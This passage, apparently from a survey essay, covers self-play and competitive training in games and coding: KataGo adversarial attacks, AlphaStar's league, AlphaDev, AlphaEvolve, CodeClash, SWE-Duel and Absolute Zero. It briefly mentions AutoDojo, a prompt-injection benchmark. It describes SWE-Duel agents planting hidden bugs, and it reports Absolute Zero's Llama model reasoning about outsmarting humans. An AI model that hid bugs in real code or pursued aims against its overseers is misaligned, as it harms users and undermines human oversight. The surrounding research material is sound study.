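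| KataGo after the arms race | nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New Go program | vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, the attacker of the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. After the arms race, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions still won 81% of games at 512 visits, but a similar attack won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The new attacker used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program.

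Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo sometimes gives away two stones in a position where it needs to recapture one, even though the rule against repeating a board position forbids the recapture. An attacker exploiting this won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though KataGo did much better with more search.

Since the vision transformer also failed, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. Playing against a single opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. This is plausible, but the experiments cannot separate the effect of self-play from a general weakness of neural networks, because every program tested used both self-play and neural networks.

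A later network that combined the two types did better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that the combined network cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24% on 24 of Wang and colleagues' games. But those games came from an existing attacker, and the earlier defences also worked well until somebody trained a new attacker. Wu said in the 2026 interview that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of known ring positions correctly because people added examples by hand. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because there are too many combinations of ring, eye and surrounding group to cover.

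### StarCraft and the problem of forgetting

A StarCraft II game has as exact a result as a Go game, but players see only the parts of the map near their own units. They must therefore commit to an army before they know what the opponent is building, and send scouts to find out. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of actions.

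StarCraft often has no best army, because unit types can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that a program playing only its current self can go round such a cycle indefinitely, because it stops practising against old strategies and forgets how to beat them.

One remedy is to play against all past versions, which researchers call fictitious self-play. In rock-paper-scissors, if the past versions chose rock, paper and scissors equally often, every choice wins a third of the games and loses a third, so switching gains nothing and the cycle stops. But in StarCraft many of these games are wasted, because the program already beats most of its past versions nearly every time. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong players.

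AlphaStar trained more often against opponents it struggled to beat. If it beat an opponent with probability x, it picked that opponent with a frequency proportional to a power of (1 − x). With a power of two, for example, three opponents that it beat 90%, 50% and 20% of the time would supply about 1%, 28% and 71% of the games.

DeepMind also trained a "league" of 12 programs for 44 days:

- Three *main agents*, one for each of the game's three races, tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and most of the rest against past members of the league.
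- Three *main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the main agents. Once an exploiter beat all the main agents in over 70% of games, or ran out of time, DeepMind saved a copy and reset it to its starting point.
- Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat.

The exploiters were not good all-round players and did not need to be. Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter among the players saved during training, but about 200 involving only main agents.

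### What human games and exploiters added

All 12 AlphaStar programs started by imitating people, using 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. Imitation alone produced a program better than 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar was penalized for moving away from human-like choices, and in some games it was rewarded for following a human player's build order. This was meant to help it explore strategies it was unlikely to discover by itself. For example, a program that fights well with ground units will do worse when it first builds aircraft, because it uses them badly. Trial and error is very unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to use them well.

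Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of each ingredient in shorter training runs, on one map and with one race:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving human-like play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |
| The same, with main exploiters | 1,693 |
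| The same, with league exploiters too | 1,824 |

On this scale, a program that never acts is rated zero, and the easiest built-in computer player, "very easy", is rated 418. Without human data, AlphaStar was rated below that player. In Go, human games gave no lasting advantage. The StarCraft result is a reason for caution about Ineffable Intelligence's plan to do without human data, although it comes from short runs with 2019 methods.

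The same experiments show that a rating can hide forgetting. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 from training against a mixture of current and past opponents. But its win rate against the past version it found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture.

The final AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official server, with limits on how fast it could act. It reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, and ranked above 99.8% of players. That is top human level, which AlphaGo Zero far exceeded in Go. AlphaStar was still improving between day 27 and day 44, when training ended, so the result doesn't show a ceiling. The games also didn't test how AlphaStar would do against an opponent that could play it repeatedly to find a weakness, as the adversary did with KataGo. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had lost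 to an earlier version, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

One part of the AlphaStar result supports the argument for coding. AlphaStar did not search ahead, and its main reward was the win or loss at the end of a very long series of actions. Reinforcement learning on code usually has the same handicap, and AlphaStar shows that training can overcome it, at least when the training starts from human games and uses a great deal of computation.

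### Blind spots in code

A coding model that sets its own tasks gets no practice on the kinds of task it never sets. If it wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, its leap-year function and its tests can contain the same mistake, just as two copies of KataGo both misjudged rings of stones. If the tasks drift away from the work people need, the model practises even less of that work.

A separate model trained to break the solver's programs could help, as the exploiters did in StarCraft. An exploiter shows a weakness by winning a legal game, but a model that searches for inputs on which a program fails also needs a specification to determine the correct output.

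Software, like StarCraft, is broad and involves a lot of hidden information. Migdał, who drew the comparison, notes that even a minimal system for practising on faults in running software would need several services, a database and realistic traffic. AlphaStar's training suggests one way to make such practice more useful. During training, the network that estimated AlphaStar's chance of winning also received information about the opponent's hidden units. In a test against fixed opponents, AlphaStar won 82% of games when trained with this information and 22% when trained without it. The person who builds a simulated outage knows its cause, so a coding system's training could use that hidden information in a similar way.

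The comparison fails on one point, because most programs have no opponent. A sorting function's correctness does not depend on what a rival does, so the function cannot get caught in a cycle of strategies, although the model that wrote it can still forget skills during training. Ordinary users also do not search for inputs that break a program, so a mistake that affects one use in 10,000 stays at that rate. That may be tolerable in a small tool, but it means 100 failures a day in a service that handles a million requests daily.

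Attackers change this, because someone who finds the bad input can send it every time. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, points out that the attacker moves last and adapts to the defence in place. The strongest defences it tested restricted where the agent could get the inputs for its tools, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Similarly, the ban on early passing stopped KataGo's first adversary without any retraining.

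## Programs judged by speed or by matches against other programs

Some programming problems are so similar to games that a version of AlphaZero can work on them directly. One is sorting very short lists. Routines for sorting long lists break them into short pieces and run the code for three, four or five items many times, so saving even one instruction in that code is worthwhile. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes AlphaDev, a DeepMind system that searched for such savings. It wrote programs in assembly, the language of individual processor instructions, as moves in a single-player game.

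### Sorting as a game

AlphaDev's game has the same parts as Go:

- The *state* is the program so far, plus the contents of memory and of the processor's registers (its fastest storage) after that program has run on some test inputs.
- A *move* adds one instruction to the end of the program, such as copying a value or comparing two values.
- The *reward* depends on how well the outputs match the correct ones, and on speed. For speed, AlphaDev either loses points for every instruction or gets a score based on measured running time.

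A correct but slow program counts as a loss. AlphaZero's tree search suits this game because the number of legal instructions is limited and running a half-written program shows what each instruction did.

The correctness of the sorting programs was unusually easy to check. If a program only compares and moves numbers, its behavior depends on their order, not their size, and three different numbers have six possible orders (13 orderings if some may be equal). The tests for three items covered every unsorted sequence, so they had no gap like the missing year 1900. AlphaDev also worked on VarInt, a routine that unpacks integers from a Google data format. Its tests were 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses, so an incorrect program could still pass.

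In the table, "VarSort 5" is a routine that sorts lists of up to five items, while "Sort 5" sorts lists of exactly five. The last column comes from separate runs in which AlphaDev trained on measured running time.

| Routine | Instructions, best human version | Instructions, AlphaDev | Cut in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 18 | 17 | – |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | – |
| Sort 5 | 46 | 42 | – |
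| VarSort 3 | 33 | 21 | 4% |
| VarSort 4 | 66 | 37 | 5% |
| VarSort 5 | 115 | 63 | 6% |
| VarInt | 31 | 27 | 67% |

One of AlphaDev's savings removes an instruction from the standard method for sorting three items. Part of that method computes the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the program only needs to find the smaller of A and B.

Engineers translated the fixed-length routines into C++, and these became part of the widely used LLVM library, the first change to its sorting code in over a decade. Lists of five items sorted up to 70% faster. The gain was about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items, because short sorts are only part of sorting a long list. The engineers also chose a 43-instruction program for five items over the 42-instruction one because it gave faster C++, so the score AlphaDev had trained on was close to what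 they wanted but not the same.

AlphaDev's 17-instruction program for sorting three items is the shortest possible with the subset of processor instructions it used, though a larger set might allow a shorter one. A brute-force search of a space of about 10³² programs took more than three days and proved that no correct program in it is shorter. The same proof is infeasible for four or more items.

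It is less clear how much AlphaZero's method contributed. Mankowitz and colleagues also ran a search that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the improvements. This search did worse than AlphaDev when it started from nothing, even after trying up to 31 trillion programs to AlphaDev's 12 million. Starting from a good human program, it matched AlphaDev on all three fixed-length sorts with less computation. AlphaDev still did better on the variable-length routines, where the number of instructions is a poor guide to speed.

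### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, also starts from an existing program, but a language model proposes the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe its loop:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple program that works, and an evaluator that gives any program a score.
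2. The system picks some of the better programs it has found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. Programs that score well join the database, and later prompts draw on them.

Always picking the highest-scoring program could limit the search to one approach. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps some variety, for example by saving the best program of each length or complexity, a technique called MAP-Elites.

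In one of DeepMind's first results, AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) that uses 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49. The saving over Strassen's method grows if a program treats a large matrix as a 4×4 grid of smaller ones and applies the new method repeatedly. For a 1,024×1,024 matrix, it can do so five times, which cuts the multiplications by about 10%, since (48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90.

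Another result was a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. DeepMind said that the rule recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. The rule was scored in a simulator, so the score was only useful to the extent that the simulator resembled the real data centres. Anyone can check the matrix result with algebra, without relying on a simulator.

Other groups soon built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), revised in March 2026, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets, it also beat two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) lists EvoX, also from March 2026, as another successor. AlphaEvolve has moved into new areas, including code that computes on encrypted data without decrypting it.

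AlphaEvolve improves only a collection of programs for one problem and leaves its language model unchanged, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network learned from each search. AlphaEvolve therefore starts an unrelated problem no better at programming than before. Its results are good evidence that search with a reliable score can beat the best human solutions, but not that a model's general coding skill will keep rising.

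### A score in place of an opponent

AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve use a score instead of an opponent. The score can still improve after a program works, so there is a record to beat until somebody reaches the best possible score.

Trying to beat a record is less helpful than playing an equal opponent, because the record gets harder to beat. If a system makes independent tries, the chance that the next one beats all n before it is 1/(n + 1), which falls from one in two after the first try to one in 100 after 99. Two equal Go players, by contrast, each win half their games however strong they become. AlphaEvolve can beat these odds because it builds on its best programs and uses a numerical score that distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt. But improvements still tend to get rarer, as they did for the four coding agents that Liu and colleagues tested.

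Many programming tasks have no useful score beyond passing. The faulty leap-year function, which checks only whether a year is divisible by 4, is wrong for three years in every 400, so a score based on the share of correct answers would give it 99.25% and the correct function 100%. That score could help a system find the correct function, but then only speed would be left to improve, and hardly anybody needs a faster leap-year function. If the tests report only pass or fail, the score no longer provides that help, because the faulty function gets the same zero as one that crashes.

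*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests are of limited use in building self-improving coding agents, because a test can't help improve a program that already passes it. The paper proposes having programs compete against opponents, as in games.

### CodeClash

In CodeClash, language models write programs that play games against each other. Each of two models starts with a simple program. In every round, each model can take up to 30 steps to read files, run experiments and edit its code. The programs then play, and the models receive the logs. They keep no memory of earlier rounds except what they have written into their files.

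There are six games, or "arenas". In BattleSnake, snakes try to survive on a grid. RoboCode is a tank battle, RobotRumble is a fight between teams of robots, and Halite is a contest for resources. The other two are poker and Core War, in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Eight models competed, and each pair played ten 15-round tournaments in every arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds.

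| Model | Overall Elo | Best arena | Worst arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,389 | Core War, 1,641 | Poker, 1,248 |
| GPT-5 | 1,360 | Poker, 1,599 | Core War, 1,199 |
| o3 | 1,343 | Halite, 1,576 | Poker, 1,277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,223 | RobotRumble, 1,361 | RoboCode, 1,033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,200 | Poker, 1,429 | Core War, 926 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,125 | RoboCode, 1,315 | Poker, 978 |
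| Grok Code Fast | 1,004 | Core War, 1,170 | Halite, 824 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | RobotRumble, 1,057 | Halite, 784 |

These ratings compare the models only with one another. Every win for one program is a loss for another, so the average win rate stays the same whether all the programs get better or all get worse. Measuring progress requires matches against an opponent that does not change.

RobotRumble's public leaderboard included gigachad, the best open-source program written by a human as of October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top model in that arena, had ten tournaments of 15 rounds each to find a way to beat it. Each round consisted of 250 simulated games, and Claude's programs lost or drew all 37,500. An opponent this strong is also hard to learn from, because results that never change don't show whether a revision improved the program. Claude could have learned more from the logs,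 but only if it read them well.

The models often edited their programs without evidence that the edits would help. Yang, Lieret and colleagues had GPT-5 review the models' work, and checked a sample of its judgements against those of people. For each model outside the Claude family, the edits in over 65% of rounds had no support from logs or tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about one in five. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, tested each new network against the old one before adopting it.

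Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall, but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. Part of that drop is expected, since a model loses more often to strong opponents and then faces the same one again. But the models had 15 rounds to adapt, and after five straight losses every model won the next round less than 15% of the time.

CodeClash tested models from 2025, and newer ones do much better against programs written by people. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 12 games from an annual contest at Tsinghua University in Beijing, using 1,920 programs that contestants had written. A model could play 128 practice matches against opponents of its choice and enter its program 16 times against the whole field. Claude Opus 5.5 finished first in six of the games. No model came first in the other six, though three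 came second in one of them, Dorado.

The models did worse in games with longer rules, measured by the number of elements in a formal description. At least one model came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. Even the simplest of the 12 games has rules more than twice as long as those of Go. This fits the idea that Go is an easy case, but the number of competitors may also explain the results. The games that no model won had 213 human programs on average, compared with 107 in the others, so first place was harder to reach.

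One model, GLM-5.3, climbed from 41st to second place in Dorado, a game in which players mine gold and train heroes. Its biggest gain, 148 Elo points, came from concentrating upgrades on two heroes instead of spreading them out. Other changes dropped it to 46th and 43rd place, and it returned to its best version each time. In three other games, it soon stopped improving even though it had matches left.

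All these models kept their weights fixed, as in AlphaEvolve, so the contests show how well a model can improve a program, not whether competing improves the model. Yang, Lieret and colleagues suggest using CodeClash for self-play training. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) trains a model for CodeClash, but by having it imitate rewritten records of a stronger model's play. This is closer to AlphaGo's initial training on human games than to AlphaGo Zero's training by self-play.

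### Programs that evolve in Core War

Developing a program to beat one particular opponent can also produce one that is good at nothing else. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, tested whether a growing set of opponents prevents this.

Core War is a 1984 game in which two or more programs, called "warriors", share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns running one instruction each. The last warrior still running wins. Code and data are not kept separate, so a warrior can overwrite its rival's instructions. Some warriors scatter instructions that crash any program that runs them, some copy themselves, and some search for the enemy before attacking.

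The surviving warriors share a fixed reward at every time step. If two warriors both last the whole battle, each scores 1. If one crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5, so a warrior gains by surviving and by eliminating its rival early.

The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and modified warriors, and the system selected which to keep based on their battle results. MAP-Elites preserved variety by saving the best warrior for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes. The results got clearly worse when the team removed this feature.

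In the first experiment, the team ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors, and the opponent stayed the same throughout each search. Of the human warriors, 89% lost to at least one evolved warrior, and 96% lost to or tied with at least one. But each evolved warrior beat or tied only 28% of the human warriors on average, so each search had mostly found a way to exploit its own target.

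In the second experiment, each new warrior had to fight all the earlier winners. The team ran this process from 96 different starting warriors and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors. Later winners beat or tied a larger share of these, so they became more general. One evolved warrior beat 80% of the human-written warriors and tied another 4%. But progress slowed over the rounds, and warriors from separate runs came to behave more alike, though their code stayed different.

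Including older opponents also reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77% compared with runs in which each warrior fought only the previous winner. But generality rose even in those runs, so it did not require a long history of opponents.

The 317 opponents were not written to beat the new warriors in particular, just as KataGo's usual opponents were not looking for its weakness with rings of stones. In the first experiment, the same search usually found a warrior that beat its chosen target, so it would probably find ways to beat many of the general warriors too. The study shows that competition can make programs better on average, but not that it makes them hard to exploit.

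### How much software fits

Optimisation suits code that runs often enough for speed or cost to matter and whose correctness is easy to check. Sorting, compression, database searches, job scheduling and the code that runs AI models on specialised chips are good candidates. They make up a small part of the code people write but use a large part of computing time, so the gains can be valuable. The gains are smaller when the improved routine is only part of a larger job, as with AlphaDev's short sorts.

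Someone also has to define the score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Many of the details became clear only after they saw early results. Mathematics is a favourable case, so this work is likely to be harder for software that has to please several groups of users.

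Contests suit programs that have rivals, such as trading systems, bidding software, spam filters and security tools, but most software has none. A payroll program needs to pay people correctly, and a second payroll program cannot beat it at that. Its owner may want lower costs or happier customers, which are the sort of broad goals that CodeClash is meant to imitate. A company can measure these, but the results depend on much besides the code and may take weeks to arrive. A Go program can finish millions of games in that time.

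For most everyday programming, then, neither a score nor a contest seems able to replace the specification, though both can help with parts of the work. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turned 15 real code repositories into a contest without changing what the software is for. One agent adds a feature and hides a bug in it. Another agent reviews the change without being told about the bug, and wins if its version passes the existing tests, the tests for the new feature and a set of hidden tests for the bug.

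An agent could easily win this game by planting a bug that nobody can find. To prevent that, a bug counts only if a fresh session of the same agent can find and repair it from the same information the opponent will get. This rule makes the game fair, but it also prevents agents from using bugs that are too hard for them to find themselves.

Eleven combinations of models and software tools played 1,500 turns. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, repaired 98.3% of the bugs it reviewed. At that rate, each result carries only about 0.12 bits of information, so GPT-5.5 would need harder opponents to learn much. Claude Opus 4.8 set the most difficult tasks and beat its reviewers 27.3% of the time, which gives about 0.85 bits per result. Within one model family, the same reviewer failed on 42.9% of the newest version's bugs, compared with 4.0% of the older versions' bugs. This is some evidence that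 opponents get harder as models improve, as they do in Go.

Minn and colleagues used the contest to compare agents, not to train them. It covers a good deal of real programming work, including writing features and reviewing and repairing code. But the agents choose the features themselves, and they can hide a bug as easily in a feature no user wants as in one that many users want.

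## Absolute Zero: self-play with a Python interpreter

The Absolute Zero Reasoner, which came out in May 2025, is a language model that not only sets coding tasks, like the agents in SWE-Duel, but also trains on them. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one model as both proposer and solver. The verifier is a Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Training repeats five steps:

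1. The model sees a few earlier tasks and a request for a different one. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input.
2. Python runs the program and records the output. The system rejects the task if the program crashes, uses a banned module or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. As solver, the model sees part of the task and works out the missing part.
4. Python checks the answer.
5. Training adjusts the model according to how well it did in both roles.

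Valid tasks go into a store that supplies examples for later proposals. Zhao and colleagues started the store with one program, a function that returns its input unchanged. The model then added its own programs before training began.

### Three tasks from one function

Absolute Zero uses three kinds of task. The faulty leap-year function, which returns True for every year divisible by 4, can supply all of them:

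- *Predict the output.* The solver sees the function and the input 1900. The right answer is True.
- *Find an input.* The solver sees the function and the output False, and has to name a year that produces it. Python runs the function on whatever year the solver gives, so 2023 and 2022 are both right.
- *Write the program.* The solver sees a short description and half of a set of examples, such as 2024 → True and 2023 → False. It has to write a function that also fits the hidden half, such as 1900 → True and 2022 → False. In this kind of task, the proposer takes a program from the store and supplies only the inputs and the description.

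A solver that applied the real leap-year rule would get the first and third tasks wrong, because Python checks answers only against what this function does. A function with a bug can therefore still be a good task. Because the program is its own specification, nobody has to write tests for it, and the verdicts are nearly as exact as those in Go. A wrong program can still pass the third kind of task if it happens to fit the few hidden examples. The model also gets no feedback on whether a program does what somebody needs.

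### The two rewards

The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s, which Zhao and colleagues estimate from eight attempts:

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

The reward is zero for a task that is impossible or that the solver always gets right. Otherwise, harder tasks receive a higher reward. If the solver succeeds in one of eight attempts, the reward is 0.875, and if it succeeds in four, the reward is 0.5.

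The proposer cannot aim for exactly one success in eight, because the attempts depend on chance. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The second term is the reward lost when all eight attempts fail. The total is highest at p ≈ 0.26, so the tasks with the highest expected reward are those the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. Each result on such a task gives about 0.82 bits by the formula for information per result, compared with one bit for a game between equal Go players. In principle, then, Absolute Zero has a reasonable substitute for an evenly matched opponent.

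The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer also loses points for invalid tasks. Before each update, the system compares every reward with the average for the same role and the same kind of task:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is that average and σ is the spread of the rewards around it. The two roles and three kinds of task give six combinations, each with its own average, so a correct answer counts for less where correct answers are common.

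### Gains in coding and mathematics

Zhao and colleagues mainly trained the general base and Coder versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Coder specialises in code, and both versions have about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The coding score below averages results on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which ask for short functions, and LiveCodeBench, which uses problems from programming contests. The mathematics score averages six benchmarks, and the overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics scores.

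| Model | Tasks used in reinforcement learning | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 base | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Absolute Zero, from base | its own | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero, from Coder | its own | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder, from Coder | 22,000 coding tasks | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| CodeR1, from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 | 12,000 coding tasks | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
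| Open-Reasoner-Zero, from base | 57,000 mathematics and science tasks | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The Coder version of Absolute Zero had the best overall score, 1.8 points ahead of Open-Reasoner-Zero. In coding, it led CodeR1, which started from a different model, by only 0.3 points. AceCoder is a closer comparison because it started from the same model as Absolute Zero, which finished 1.6 points ahead of it. Absolute Zero also trained for more steps than such models usually do, so the source of the tasks was not the only difference. Still, tasks the model invented were about as useful for coding as thousands of tasks from people.

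Most of the coding gain was on contest problems. The Coder model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 19.9% to 31.7%, while its MBPP+ score rose only from 69.3% to 69.6%. The general model got slightly worse on HumanEval+.

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that bigger models gained more, but this trend comes entirely from mathematics. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall, respectively. Their gains were 7.7, 15.2 and 22.8 points in mathematics, and 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 in coding. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend in either direction, but these results don't suggest that self-play on these tasks helps coding more as models grow.

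Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model improved more when trained on human-made tasks than on ones it made itself. Absolute Zero raised its coding score from 28.5 to 31.6, while training on 8,500 human-made mathematics problems raised it to 33.7. The Llama version of Absolute Zero also produced worrying reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues see this as a reason for people to keep overseeing such training even when they no longer choose the tasks.

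When the team started with a store of programs from LeetCode, a website for practising coding problems, coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point as without them. Extra rewards for complicated or varied tasks made no significant difference.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "with Zero Data", and according to the abstract of the conference version, the method uses no external human or distillation data (answers from another model used for training). Both phrases describe the self-play stage, which starts from a pretrained language model. Qwen2.5 had already learned from a vast amount of text and code written by people, and its Coder version solved 80.5% of HumanEval+ before self-play.

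Absolute Zero used almost no task data, but it depended on a great deal of human data. AlphaGo Zero used neither, so in this respect Absolute Zero is more like AlphaStar, which started from human games. People also chose Absolute Zero's three kinds of task and wrote the prompts requesting challenging ones.

The results depend on the model's prior training. Coder started 3.6 points below the general model in mathematics and finished 0.7 points above it after the same self-play training. Llama, which started much weaker, gained less than either.

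### How much the proposer adds

Absolute Zero's proposer seems to matter much less than an improving opponent does in Go. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general model only as a solver, its coding score fell from 55.2 to 54.8 and its mathematics score from 38.4 to 36.0.

*CompassPlay* (2026) repeated the experiment with the Coder model and partly different benchmarks. Over three runs, Absolute Zero raised the average coding score from 46.6 to 56.9 and the mathematics score from 40.5 to 47.7. A single run that trained only the solver reached 55.0 and 48.0. Training the proposer therefore added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics. (Two of the three coding benchmarks here ask for a program's input or output, which is what Absolute Zero practises, so the gains in coding say less about writing software.)

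These comparisons may understate the value of an adapting proposer. Both roles share one network, so training the solver also changes the proposer, even if the proposer gets no reward of its own. Solve rate may also be a poor guide to what is worth practising, since the solver can learn quite different things from two equally difficult tasks.

*CompassPlay* tests a more selective reward for the proposer. It works out how training on a new task would change the solver's parameters, and compares this with the change that 32 mathematics problems from an existing collection would produce. The proposer gets a larger reward the more closely the directions of the two changes agree. This raised the scores to 58.4 in coding and 50.4 in mathematics. The solver never trained on the 32 problems, so this small amount of outside data helped only by steering the proposer.

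### How self-play changes the model

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, asked whether Absolute Zero gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a task with success probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

As an invented example, suppose a model solves one task on 5% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt per task, the average success rate rises from 3.5% to 45%. With 500 attempts per task, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one could still solve only the first.

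The real results followed the same pattern, but much more weakly. Models trained with Absolute Zero did better than their base models when both had few attempts. With hundreds or thousands of attempts, the base models did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues conclude that self-play mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, as ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards seems to do, but preserves more of the range of problems a model can solve.

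They also argue that Absolute Zero cannot go beyond its base model. In the simplified form of Chae and colleagues' argument, the probability of giving answer y to task x changes at each step by

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) · w(y, x) / Z(x)

The weight w is larger for answers with higher rewards, and Z keeps the probabilities adding up to one. An answer with zero probability stays at zero, however large its weight. The model never samples that answer, so it never receives a reward for it.

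The mathematics is correct, but it restricts real models less than it appears to. A language model normally gives every possible answer at least some tiny probability, so the strict version excludes almost nothing. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network also gave good moves some probability, and search found them. A second version limits the factor by which the total probability of very unlikely answers can grow at each step. But growth of 10% per step, for example, would multiply that probability by almost 14,000 in 100 steps. The formula also treats each answer separately, whereas a neural network that learns one solution often gets better at similar ones.

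Some evidence also suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 mathematics model and suggests that too much practice on problems the model can already solve hides its new gains. When the model trained only on problems it had not yet solved, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. The base model's abilities are therefore probably not a hard limit, though no one has shown that Absolute Zero exceeds them.

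Chae and colleagues found other changes during training:

- The proposer's tasks got harder, as a reward for difficulty should make them. The trained solver also wrote longer answers to the harder ones.
- The model's outputs became less varied, as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning. Variety fell more slowly in the proposer role, and an experiment with an untrained proposer preserved more of it. Losing variety makes it harder to stumble on new solutions, so it may help explain why gains level off.
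- In the 7-billion-parameter Coder model, self-play left about 46% of the parameters unchanged. The figure was 94–98% for two models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 3% for one trained on example answers. These were public models with different training recipes, so self-play may not be the cause.
- A proposer reward that peaked at a solve rate of one half made final accuracy 2% lower. By the information formula it should have helped, which again suggests that a task's difficulty is only part of its value.

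### What an interpreter can teach

A reliable check is still useful. R-Zero, another system in which a model sets its own questions, has no interpreter and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 15-round run of R-Zero on mathematics with a small Qwen model, in which accuracy peaked in the fourth round and later declined. R-Zero and Absolute Zero differ in other ways, but majority voting can reward a mistake that the model makes consistently, while a check against Python's output rejects a wrong answer however often the model repeats it.

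The main objection to Absolute Zero is that a Python interpreter can teach every detail of the language, but not the far larger body of knowledge and experience in real codebases. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* by imagining a person whose only teacher is the interpreter. Nobody can work out from the rules of Python how a particular payment service handles a failed transfer, or why a team split a program into certain parts.

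The leap-year rule is a small example. The solver can use Python to check that 1900 is divisible by 4, but whether 1900 was a leap year depends on a calendar that people designed. Python's calendar module contains the rule, but Absolute Zero bans that module from its tasks. The model may well have learned the rule in pretraining. Self-play can then help it use the rule correctly, but cannot supply the rule if the model hasn't learned it.

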